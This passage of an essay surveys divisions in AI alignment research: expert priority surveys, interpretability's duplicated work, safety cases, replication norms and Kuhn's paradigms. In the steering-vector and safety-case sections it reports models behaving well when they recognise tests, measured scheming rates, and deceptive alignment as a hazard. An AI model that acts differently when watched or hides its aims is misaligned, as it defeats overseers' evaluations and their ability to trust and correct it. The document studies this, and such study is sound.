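For each area, respondents rated their agreement with two statements, again from 1 to 5. The first, on importance, was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. The second, on tractability, was that another $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues ranked the areas by multiplying the two average ratings. The table shows the five highest-ranked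 areas and four others.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | People rating importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 3 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
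| Tests for dangerous cyber abilities | 4.50 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Analysis of features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 7 |

The exact order means little, since the top area's perfect score for importance comes from only three people. The preference for testing and monitoring over theory is better supported. Sixteen people rated the detection of hidden or unmeasured abilities, which came sixth, with average scores of 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations about agents that are part of the world they reason about, came 59th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. But judging tractability by a two-year, $10 million effort puts slow theoretical work at a disadvantage, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge.

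No single panel rated all the approaches. The people who rated embedded agency had chosen theory as one of their areas of expertise, while those who rated tests for weapons knowledge had chosen evaluation. If theorists judge their own subject more harshly than evaluators judge theirs, the ranking will partly reflect that difference.

### How an average hides a split

Suppose ten people rate an area's importance. If all ten answer 3, the average is 3. If five answer 1 and five answer 5, the average is also 3, even though half think the area is vital and half think it is nearly useless. A funder who saw only the average would treat these cases alike, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0 in the first case and 4 in the second.

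Something similar happened with the analysis of features and circuits, which tries to identify the parts of a neural network and work out what they do. Its average importance was 3.43, between "neutral" and "agree", with a variance of 2.95. If that is the sample variance, which divides by six here, only two sets of seven answers would produce these figures, and neither includes a neutral answer: 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2 and 1, or 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1.

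Specialists in interpretability agreed much more about validating and applying their methods, which they rated 4.38 for importance on average, with a variance of 0.55. They seem to agree that interpretability should be put to practical use, but to disagree about whether it is worth taking models apart piece by piece. A single average for all of interpretability would have hidden this difference. The most disputed area was verifiable and robust architectures, part of the work on formal guarantees, with a variance of 2.63 for importance and 2.97 for tractability.

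### Goals or facts?

O'Brien and colleagues list the ten areas on which experts disagreed most. Across those ten, the variance averages 2.10 for importance and 2.08 for tractability, so the experts were about as divided over what would help as over what is feasible. The importance ratings are predictions about whether solving a problem would prevent severe harm, which the survey defined for everyone, so the variance in them doesn't reflect disagreement about goals.

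*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger study, did separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer, see how the group answered, and can then revise their answers. Their disagreements about who is vulnerable to which risks were largely factual, while those about who is responsible were largely about values, such as whether companies that supply infrastructure should answer for harm caused by interacting AI systems. The typical expert expected substantial harm, but the experts differed sharply on how likely a catastrophe is. They disagreed more about misalignment than about many other risks, and there are no historical accident rates for misalignment that could settle the matter. The experts were not asked how feasible it would be to reduce any of the risks.

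*Why They Disagree* (2025) supports the same conclusion, though it analyses arguments about AI risk rather than surveying researchers. It attributes about 37% of disagreements in the existential risk debate to different causal models (accounts of what leads to what), 25% to forecasts, 19% to other facts, 16% to values and 3% to definitions.

On this evidence, experts who debate catastrophic risk disagree mostly about what is true. This gives some support to Jha and colleagues' assumption that researchers with other priorities find an AI takeover implausible. But the surveys could easily have missed a disagreement about goals, because people with different goals may not have answered. O'Brien and colleagues asked people to rate 20 areas under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and had to drop all 20 because too few people rated them.

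### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

An older survey, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), compared alignment researchers' own opinions with the opinions they attributed to one another. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop recruited about 125 researchers, almost all through a post on the forum LessWrong, and their company, AE Studio, gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Respondents rated statements of the form "I think X", and later "I think the community believes X".

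Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. They also predicted that their colleagues would see alignment research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, though most respondents rejected that view. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a longer version of the results, reports that respondents were also more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than they expected one another to be. In all three cases, respondents thought their colleagues were more alarmed, or stricter, than those colleagues said they were. A researcher who wrongly believes that others object to any work that might improve capabilities could decide not to propose a joint project with an AI company.

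However, these may not all be errors. Respondents were predicting the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared their predictions with the answers of the people who filled in its survey. If researchers who expected AGI soon were too busy to reply, the predictions could have been right about the community even though they didn't match the sample. One reader who had abandoned the survey thought the respondents were probably more junior and less involved than "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year.

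Respondents were much better at predicting which research their colleagues favoured. They put evaluations and interpretability first, followed by methods for controlling or adjusting models, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and theory last. This agrees with the ratings O'Brien and colleagues later collected, but popularity is not evidence that an approach will work. The same respondents generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed before AGI and that existing agendas did not cover the plausible approaches well. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is easier to measure and more prestigious. They have an interest in saying so, since AE Studio itself pursues neglected approaches.

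In their free-text answers, respondents complained that the field had no consensus on research strategy and no objective measure of anyone's impact. AE Studio used a language model to summarise these answers, so it is unclear how many people made each complaint.

### Surveys from 2026

No 2026 survey appears to have asked alignment researchers to rate one another's approaches. AE Studio's 2024 survey did, but only for broad families of work. The research group CaML has put disputed claims to both a panel of 15 alignment researchers, including Scott Alexander and David Manheim, and readers of a forum. CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II* promises to compare the two sets of answers.

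The nearest substitute is *Survey of AI safety leaders* (2026), which reports answers collected in February from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk. They rated whether the community should spend less or more of its resources on various problems, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The average for a takeover by misaligned AI was −0.14, almost neutral, but this again hid a split. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more, while people who expected it later leaned clearly towards spending less. Different forecasts therefore explain at least part of the disagreement about priorities.

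When respondents were asked which of 14 fields were most in need of significantly more resources, only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy and policy came top. Respondents may still have considered technical research important, since the question was only about the need for extra resources.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Field's survey and the one by O'Brien and colleagues both had response rates of about 10%. Of the other two samples, one came from an open forum and the other from a guest list. One critic of the summit survey guessed that the invitees represent perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk, and noted that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for some of the priorities that ranked highest. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered the survey before reading the memos.

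Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question beforehand, with a median answer between 40% and 60%. Who responded can't explain the whole difference, because the wording changed slightly and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys. But we can't assume that people who attend a talk on existential risk, or who answer a long questionnaire about it, are typical of anyone else.

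Even in a representative sample, people could agree with the same statement but interpret it differently. Respondents to the summit survey estimated the probability of human extinction or "permanent human disempowerment" by 2100, and their median answer was 25%. One respondent didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another included permanent disempowerment in their estimate but thought it might not be bad. These two could have given the same percentage while expecting very different futures. When answering about spending, some people seem to have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one problem means less for another, while others may have wanted spending on every problem to grow.

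The widest agreement in Field's survey has the same weakness. Field calls it a point of consensus that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% agreed. But 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern. But respondents also had different catastrophes in mind. Asked about the top misconception, one wrote that the most pressing risk was not an evil AI but "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow harms such as fake news and growing inequality. Either could agree that researchers should worry about catastrophe and still see no reason to work on controlling a superintelligence.

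## Cases of duplicated work and missed results

Two research groups lose nothing by ignoring each other if neither has anything the other needs. To show that the division of alignment research has done harm, we have to find a result that one group already had and another could have used, and then estimate what the second group lost by missing it. Publication dates often make the first step easy, but the second is hard, and almost no one has tried it.

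### How "mechanistic" came to describe a community

The best-documented case is interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups that studied the insides of language models with similar aims and methods but hardly read each other's work for several years. The older group came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It had published analyses of language networks since 2016 and run its own workshop, BlackBoxNLP, since 2018. The newer group came largely from the AI safety community and called its work mechanistic interpretability.

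Chris Olah coined that name in 2020 for research on image models at OpenAI. At the time, most people who tried to explain image models made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, and confidence in these maps was falling. Olah wanted a separate name for attempts to reverse-engineer a network, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. This approach was new in computer vision, but in 2021 the project's researchers, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where the NLP group already had similar goals.

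The word "mechanistic" then took on other meanings, and Saphra and Wiegreffe find four in use. The strictest covers only research that finds the causal steps inside a model that lead from input to output. A looser one covers any study of a model's internals. People also use the word for whatever members of the newer community produce, and lately for all interpretability research. In 2019, for example, NLP researchers found a causal link between syntax and attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which other words it draws on when processing a word. Their work is mechanistic in the strictest sense, but not in the sense that refers to the newer community.

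This social meaning produced some odd classifications. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, who now leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, listed activation patching as a mechanistic method. Activation patching means copying part of a model's internal activity from one run into another to see how the output changes. Nanda credited the technique to a paper on editing models but classed that paper as non-mechanistic. Other researchers had already applied the technique to neural networks in 2020.

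### Probing, before and after the newcomers

Probing is a good technique to trace from one group to the other. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity. For example, to find out if a language model tracks whether a noun is singular or plural, they run thousands of sentences through the model, record the list of numbers it produces internally at each noun, and train the probe to sort these lists into singular and plural. If the probe also works on new sentences, the numbers must contain that information.

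NLP researchers began probing in 2016, and by 2018 they had found that many probes seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model's activity. If a probe is right 95% of the time on the trained model and 96% of the time on random numbers, its accuracy is weak evidence of what the model has learned, because the probe may have learned to do the sorting itself. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. They also worried that a model might contain information it never uses, and in 2018 and 2021 they published ways to check this by intervening in the model, for instance by deleting the information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changed.

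From about 2023, mechanistic researchers used probes too, along with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary during training and rewrites each list of a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Researchers hope that each entry stands for one concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the sparse autoencoder as a kind of probe that doesn't need labelled examples, and point out that NLP researchers had published on sparse encodings since 2018. Critics said that these dictionaries, like the early probes, showed what information was present but not what the model did with it. In 2024 researchers proposed checking the dictionaries by intervening in the model, as NLP researchers had done with probes in 2018.

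The newer group also made original discoveries. The best known is the induction head, which helps a model continue a pattern. If the text so far is "ABABA", some attention heads find an earlier "A", others attend to what followed it, and the model predicts "B". NLP researchers had described individual attention heads, but the newer group explained how heads work together. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this excited the older group too. They also say that mechanistic researchers confirm their findings about attention heads by intervention more often than earlier researchers did.

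Mechanistic interpretability and NLP researchers overlooked each other's work partly because of where they published. Until the middle of 2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some argued against formal publication in case it helped others build dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers did not know that this work existed. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their reading lists with papers from 2021 or 2022, which left out earlier NLP research. When the mechanistic group began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that it was reinventing their tools. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper failed to engage with about five years of work on its subject.

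According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. The work on induction heads supports this reply, but the work on probing does not, because there the two groups used much the same tool to ask much the same question. Saphra and Wiegreffe mostly sympathise with the older group, but they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing in energy and money, including millions of dollars in research grants. NLP researchers who now call their own work mechanistic have benefited from this.

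There is good evidence that the newer group repeated earlier methods and earlier arguments about them, but nobody has estimated how much time reading the earlier work would have saved.

### The turn to "pragmatic" interpretability

In late 2025, part of the newer group gave up the goal that had set it apart, which was to reverse-engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team would instead pick practical safety problems, test its methods on measurable tasks, and start with the simplest method that might work.

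Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first it judged them by how accurately they reconstructed a model's internal activity for a given number of dictionary entries. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a better score was useful for, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda doubts that he learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tried to put the method to use. It had predicted that probes built on dictionary entries would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model distinguishes the people and places it knows about from those it doesn't. When researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, ordinary probes and steering vectors worked better.

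A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract to change its behaviour. Google DeepMind takes its main example from Anthropic, which found no misalignment when it ran its existing tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this simple method, despite the effort researchers had put into them.

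Both winning tools have roots in the older literature. NLP researchers had used probes since 2016, and Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors back to the arithmetic on word representations that became popular in 2013, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes out close to "queen". By reading more widely, the team could have learned early on to compare any new method with simple baselines, since the dispute over probing had been largely about that. But this might not have saved them a year, because no older paper could have shown how well sparse autoencoders would do on models that did not exist yet, and somebody still had to test them.

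The turn weakens the mechanistic researchers' reply, because one of their leading teams now says that a very incomplete understanding of a model is enough to be useful. The team still counts full reverse-engineering as one bet among several. Nanda is blunter, saying that attempts at near-complete understanding contributed basically nothing to the Sonnet 4.5 work. According to the interviewer Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". But the change is far from universal. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that 30 to 60 people work full-time in the new style, while Wiblin says mechanistic interpretability has hundreds of researchers, up from a handful five years earlier.

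### Safety cases without safety engineering

Alignment researchers openly borrowed the safety case from other industries rather than reinventing it, but critics complain that they left out most of it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced it in 1965, and it later spread to aircraft, cars and healthcare. In 2024, two papers proposed safety cases for the most capable AI models, and both gave the method's use in such industries as a reason. Anthropic and Google DeepMind soon mentioned safety cases in their safety policies, and the UK's AI Security Institute started a research programme on them.

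In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this work with established practice in safety assurance, the engineering discipline that safety cases come from. They argue that a method's success elsewhere is a reason to use it only if the parts responsible for that success are kept.

Feakins and colleagues think alignment researchers have neglected two of these parts. One is that a safety case should cover a system's whole life. Engineers start it while they are designing the system and keep revising it until they retire the system. The alignment versions mostly concern whether to release a finished model, and they rely on the developer having found no dangerous behaviour in it. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions at every stage to reduce the chance of harm, and that test flights without a crash are only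 part of the evidence for that.

The other part is hazard analysis. Before building the argument, engineers list the events that could cause harm, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, reduce the risk where they can, and record who accepts the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues find the alignment papers vague about what counts as a hazard. One paper considers only catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned a goal slightly different from the intended one becomes a hazard only when the likely damage passes that threshold, and who would decide.

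They also list mistakes. One alignment paper suggests turning safety cases into fixed standards, although regulators chose safety cases to avoid such standards. In another, a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. Alignment researchers have also repeated at least one old debate. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an alignment researcher, criticised safety cases for their effect on people's reasoning and urged developers to focus on gathering evidence. Engineers had long worried about "paper safety", meaning safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and a British inquiry had discussed it in 2009 after the loss of a military aircraft.

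Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative safety case, using a notation that breaks a main goal into smaller goals until each rests on evidence. The main goal is that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. It branches into two hazardous events: the model helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. For each event, the argument covers what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards.

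For weapons, they go through the reduction of risk in steps:

1. The model knows about such weapons because its training data include relevant information, and the data are too vast for a developer to remove all of it.
2. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but some users will still get round the refusals.
3. The developer then adds deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.
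4. The "risk owner", the person or organisation responsible, decides whether to accept the remaining risk or do more.

The last step is the weakest. Its example of a remaining risk is that human feedback makes models flatter their users. That is a side effect of the treatment, and it does not show how often the model would still help someone build a weapon, which a regulator would most want to know.

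The other branch has a deeper difficulty. Feakins and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, that deliberative alignment can cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the developer might accept the remainder. But these figures come from tests, and a model that recognises a test can look safer than it is, as Sonnet 4.5 did. An aircraft engine doesn't run better because it is being tested, so alignment researchers have a reason to depart from established practice. The problem also supports the argument for considering the whole life of a system, because evidence about how the developer trained the model matters more if tests of the finished model are unreliable.

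Standard risk assessment also works poorly for extinction. It combines the probability of a harm with its severity, so if the severity is practically infinite, even a tiny probability is unacceptable. Feakins and colleagues respond with a British principle that requires a developer to keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. But if the possible loss is infinite, hardly any cost is out of proportion to it, so the principle doesn't give the developer a stopping point.

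Feakins and colleagues concede that formal proofs and many numerical methods from safety engineering will probably not work for large AI models. They also concede that a few alignment papers briefly discuss the whole life of a system. They make a good case that alignment researchers overlooked relevant work, but their example is a sketch for an imaginary system, and they don't identify a danger that developers missed by using the thinner version.

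### Who checks the results

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) complains that researchers too rarely check one another's results, which is nearly the opposite of the earlier complaint that they repeat or overlook what others have done. He argues that ordinary machine learning aims at good average performance, whereas a safety claim is about the worst case and therefore needs independent attempts to refute it. He proposes a code of eight principles for alignment research and supports it with a pilot study of 10 papers.

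| What Navaie looked for | Papers out of 10 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Independent verification of the central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Explicit limitations or remaining risk | 9 | 60–98% |
| Complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Four of the papers were about learning from human feedback, three about safety evaluation and attempts to break models, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research, because the confidence interval for the share of papers that have it goes no higher than 28%. If the share were 28%, a random sample of 10 papers would include none with independent verification about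 4% of the time.

The interval allows for chance in the choice of papers but not for errors in judging them. Navaie judged all 10 papers himself, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. He presents the figures as indicative and is working on a larger study of at least 30 papers with two readers.

A bigger study with the same test would still be flawed, because the test depends on what each paper itself cites. A paper that reports a result for the first time usually can't cite a replication of it, so it would normally count as unverified even if five other groups confirmed the result a year later. The pilot therefore shows that these researchers published before anyone outside had checked their main claim, but not whether anyone checked it afterwards. It also has no comparison group. Navaie himself says that independent replication is uncommon in ordinary machine learning,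 so its absence here may have little to do with divisions within alignment research.

The result for worst-case testing is more relevant to those divisions. All four papers that reported worst-case tests were about breaking models or making them robust, and none of the six on human feedback or interpretability reported any. If the larger study finds the same pattern, it would suggest that researchers apply different standards of evidence in different approaches. Some of the difference would be reasonable, though, since a paper on how a model does addition may have no worst case to report.

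Navaie also scored eight well-known papers, published between 2017 and 2023, against his principles on a scale from 0 to 2. For independent verification, the papers on human feedback averaged 0.75, the single papers on interpretability and robustness each scored 1, and the two papers on safety evaluation scored 0. His statement that independent verification scored near zero in every group doesn't match these scores. The principle also asks researchers to share what others would need to repeat their work, so some papers may have earned points for that without any outside check.

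Navaie wants more deliberate repetition, in which a team tries to break a known result and can then tell others whether to trust it. The NLP researchers complained of too much accidental repetition. Teams that repeat a result unknowingly seldom say whether their findings agree with the earlier ones, so someone else has to compare them. Accidental repetition still has some value as evidence. In 2020, researchers on both sides of the interpretability divide reported that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, which is more convincing than a report from one side alone. It is harder to see any value in going through the same argument about missing causal tests twice.

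### Costs to newcomers, reviewers and lawmakers

In 2022 Kirchner and colleagues wrote that alignment research was hard for newcomers to find their way into, because researchers shared ideas quickly across many channels and the field was too young to have a unifying paradigm. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. The late starting dates of the interpretability guides are firmer evidence, because a student who relied on those guides would not have learned that the NLP work existed. Established researchers can be confused about terms too. In 2024 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that he still didn't fully understand the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability, and that it seemed to depend mainly on whom the authors knew.

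Reviewers may not share the ideal of alignment behind the work they judge, so Jha and colleagues recommend separate reviewers and conferences for different ideals. This would probably lead to fairer verdicts on what a paper sets out to do, but the interpretability case suggests that narrower pools of reviewers could also overlook earlier work more often. By 2024, mechanistic researchers had begun to submit papers to general machine-learning conferences but still mostly avoided the specialist NLP tracks, where reviewers were most likely to recognise an old idea. Similarly, Feakins and colleagues report that none of the alignment papers they cite on safety cases had gone through formal peer review.

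For lawmakers, the obvious example is the EU's AI Act, which leaves "alignment with human intent" undefined. The phrase could mean the intent of the developer, the user or the public. Divisions among researchers may not be the main reason it is undefined, since legislators often leave terms for regulators and courts to interpret. Jha and colleagues warn of a mix-up over tests, but they have not seen one happen.

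A less prominent but better documented example comes from research on safety cases. One of the early alignment papers on the subject briefly suggested that reviewers also consider "risk cases", which set out a system's dangers instead of arguing that it is safe. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose intended readers include governments, then cited the recommendation. But safety engineers had originally proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected the idea. Anyone in safety assurance who knew this history could have pointed it out before the report was published. It is unclear whether any government has acted on the recommendation.

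## Whether alignment research needs a single paradigm

A shared paradigm might have prevented some of this duplicated work, because students in a field with a paradigm all learn from the same earlier achievements. Alignment researchers who discuss paradigms usually start from Thomas Kuhn, but they draw conflicting advice from him, and his account only partly fits alignment.

### How the study of electricity got its paradigm

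Kuhn's fullest example of a field acquiring its first paradigm is electricity, which he describes in *The Route to Normal Science*, the second chapter of his 1962 book. In the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views of electricity as important experimenters. Some took attraction and the electricity produced by rubbing as the basic phenomena. They explained repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had recently discovered. Others gave attraction and repulsion equal weight but couldn't explain much about conduction either. Still others treated electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors but had trouble explaining attraction and repulsion. Most of them read one another's work, yet their theories had only a family resemblance.

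Some of those who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it. In the early 1740s this led at least two experimenters, working independently, to the Leyden jar, a glass vessel that stores electric charge. Kuhn thinks that someone exploring nature casually might never have discovered it. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, which was the best argument for his theory. The theory could also account for nearly all the effects that the rival groups had studied, but it still had no good explanation of why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Kuhn considers this normal, because a paradigm has to seem better than its competitors but never explains every fact.

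Electricians could now stop arguing about foundations and study chosen phenomena in detail, often with special equipment. They still argued for years about Robert Symmer's 1759 proposal that there were two electrical fluids instead of one. But they soon concluded that no experiment could distinguish the two versions, so the argument did not hold up their work. Other electricians ignored those who kept to the older views. Franklin wrote that his rival Nollet lived to see himself the last of his sect, apart from one pupil.

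### Explaining one's ideas or solving other people's problems

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, applied Kuhn's ideas to alignment in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). He thinks alignment researchers are still missing the right "frames", by which he means, as he explains in *The Plan*, that they don't know which questions are the most important to ask. Newcomers will therefore have to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames, tools and strategy to people who don't share them. They need to do this to get funding and useful comments, and Wentworth thinks the field needs it too, because discussion spreads ideas and eventually creates a paradigm. He quotes Kuhn's remark that writers on optics before Newton often addressed rival schools as much as nature.

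Another alignment researcher disagreed, arguing that a paradigm wins by producing results that even its rivals find impressive, not by people with different frames talking until they agree on some average of their views. On this view, researchers should find out which problems people in other camps consider important and work on those problems with their own frames. The critic suggested asking people as different as Soares, Christiano, Leike, Dan Hendrycks and David Bau, but added that researchers first have to develop their frames by solving something.

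Kuhn's text supports the critic on the main point. He writes that paradigms win by being better than their competitors at solving "a few problems that the group of practitioners has come to recognize as acute". His passage on optics describes talk between schools as a symptom of having no common ground, and the electricians read each other's books for decades without converging. But Kuhn's history does not quite support the critic's advice. The inventors of the Leyden jar followed an idea that explained attraction and repulsion poorly, without first asking their rivals which problems mattered. That idea led them to a device so strange that explaining it was an achievement.

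Wentworth also tells newcomers to ask what the most important problems in the field are and how they are going to solve them, and to bring in knowledge that others lack, as he has done with systems biology and economics. This advice is incomplete because it doesn't say who has to agree that a problem is important. Other camps may not value a solution if only the researcher's own camp thinks the problem matters.

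More explanation might not bring the camps closer. One researcher who writes on the Alignment Forum says people can do pre-paradigmatic research by finding what is wrong with someone else's paradigm or by finding a useful new one. In this researcher's experience, the forum rewards the criticism much more. If that is right, people who explain their frames at length will mostly give others more to criticise.

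### Several paradigms at once

A 2021 proposal rejects the search for a single paradigm and compares alignment with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard it is to compute things. A trained reader can place a new paper in that field without knowing who wrote it, because it usually contains one of a few kinds of result, such as a proof that a problem needs at least a certain amount of computing time. A reader of the Alignment Forum has to guess how a post fits into alignment research from the author's name and keywords.

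A paradigm would solve this, but the proposal's author saw two ways of getting one and disliked both. Alignment researchers could all study one fundamental idea, such as agency, in the hope that fully understanding it would make alignment easy. But in older sciences, the first paradigm rarely suited the questions that later scientists found fundamental, and replacing it took decades or centuries. Alternatively, researchers could agree now on what kind of AI to expect and what counts as good behaviour, and work only on that version of the problem. This would give everyone well-defined tasks, but they might be the wrong ones.

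The author preferred to sort research by what it contributes. Some of it defines what we mean by "AIs" or by "well-behaved", some works out what those definitions imply, and some looks for solutions once the definitions are in place. One paper can do more than one of these. The work on logical induction, for example, sets a standard for how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved, and shows that a reasoner can meet it. Researchers could use several paradigms at once as long as they said which definitions they were assuming. Stating those definitions would have exposed the confusion over "scalable oversight", since people who used the term in 2016 had different AIs in mind than people who use it now.

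Other researchers were not sure anyone opposed the proposal. One doubted that anybody wanted to settle on a paradigm soon, and the author admitted having heard the idea only in private conversations. Another pointed out that a scheme for fitting several paradigms together is a loose kind of paradigm, and asked what anyone should do differently as a result.

According to Kuhn, a field can't adopt a paradigm just by deciding to, because someone first has to achieve something that wins people over. Funders could still put most of their money into one approach before that happened. This would narrow the field in the way the proposal warns against, without the success that made narrowness worthwhile for the electricians. Kuhn grants that research under a paradigm has "drastically restricted vision", but argues that the restriction forces scientists to study a small area in great depth. He also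 thinks the restriction is temporary, since scientists begin to behave differently once their paradigm stops working.

This last argument depends on scientists surviving the discovery that their paradigm has failed. People who expect only one chance to align a superintelligence can't assume this, so they have a reason to keep rival approaches going that eighteenth-century researchers of electricity did not have.

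Another reason for wanting several paradigms is that alignment may be more like engineering than science, as a commenter on the 2021 proposal thought. Engineers use different methods for different problems, and sometimes have two methods for the same one. A programmer, for example, can repeat a step with a loop or with a function that calls itself. Kuhn sets medicine, technology and law apart from the sciences because they exist mainly to meet a need in society. He notes that a group has usually founded its journals and societies when it first accepted a paradigm, but he claims this only for the sciences. Alignment research also exists to meet an outside need, so its lack of a paradigm may be less of a defect than it would be in physics.

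A field of this kind can even make decisions while its experts disagree. Koen Holtman, an alignment researcher, served on the committee that was writing safety standards to support the EU's AI Act. When someone objected that experts disagree about what evidence would show a powerful AI system to be safe, Holtman answered that "deciding not to agree is always an option". If the committee's experts can't agree on how to verify that a kind of system is safe enough, the standard will contain no way for that system to comply, though the Act gives companies some other legal routes to the market. The committee can therefore finish its work without a common theory. But its rule only keeps doubtful systems off the market, and researchers still have to find out how to make them safe.

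### Whose field is pre-paradigmatic?

Some people dispute the label "pre-paradigmatic". Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations, applies it to alignment as a whole in *Pre-paradigmatic*, but says that agent foundations is trying to find a paradigm for a generally accepted cluster of phenomena and problems. If so, researchers in agent foundations already have more in common than the early electricians, who did not agree on which phenomena were fundamental.

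An alignment researcher outside the effective altruism movement made a stronger objection in a comment on a series of posts about finding a paradigm for AGI safety. The researcher had seen the whole field called pre-paradigmatic almost exclusively on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, and in courses and research agendas from the same community. The researcher concluded that this description reflects the community more than the alignment problem.

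The commenter also explained why people might want to keep the label. Several funders connected with effective altruism had said they wanted to support pre-paradigmatic research, which gives researchers a reason to stay at that stage. Readers often voted for posts that took the first steps towards a new paradigm, but seldom for posts that used an existing one to design a safety mechanism. People who reject every existing paradigm as fundamentally flawed also don't have to read other people's research or consider the policies that might follow from it.

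This is the impression of one commenter, who had written some of the less popular kind of post. The incentives, even if real, don't make the label false, and neither does work that takes some paradigm for granted. Like alignment researchers now, early electricians lacked an achievement that all their groups accepted, even though each group had a theory and designed experiments around it.

Kuhn's book does support a weaker form of the objection. He admitted that his distinction between the periods before and after a field's first paradigm was much too schematic, because each competing school is guided by something much like a paradigm. Another reader suggested to the commenter that interpretability and work on biased data were paradigmatic, whereas agent foundations and Christiano's amplification were not. The commenter replied that interpretability and work on biased data had the support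 of the machine-learning community, and that the other two were paradigmatic within a smaller community. On this view, alignment research would consist of several small fields that already have paradigms. Mechanistic interpretability fits this description well, since newcomers learned it from a common set of recent papers.

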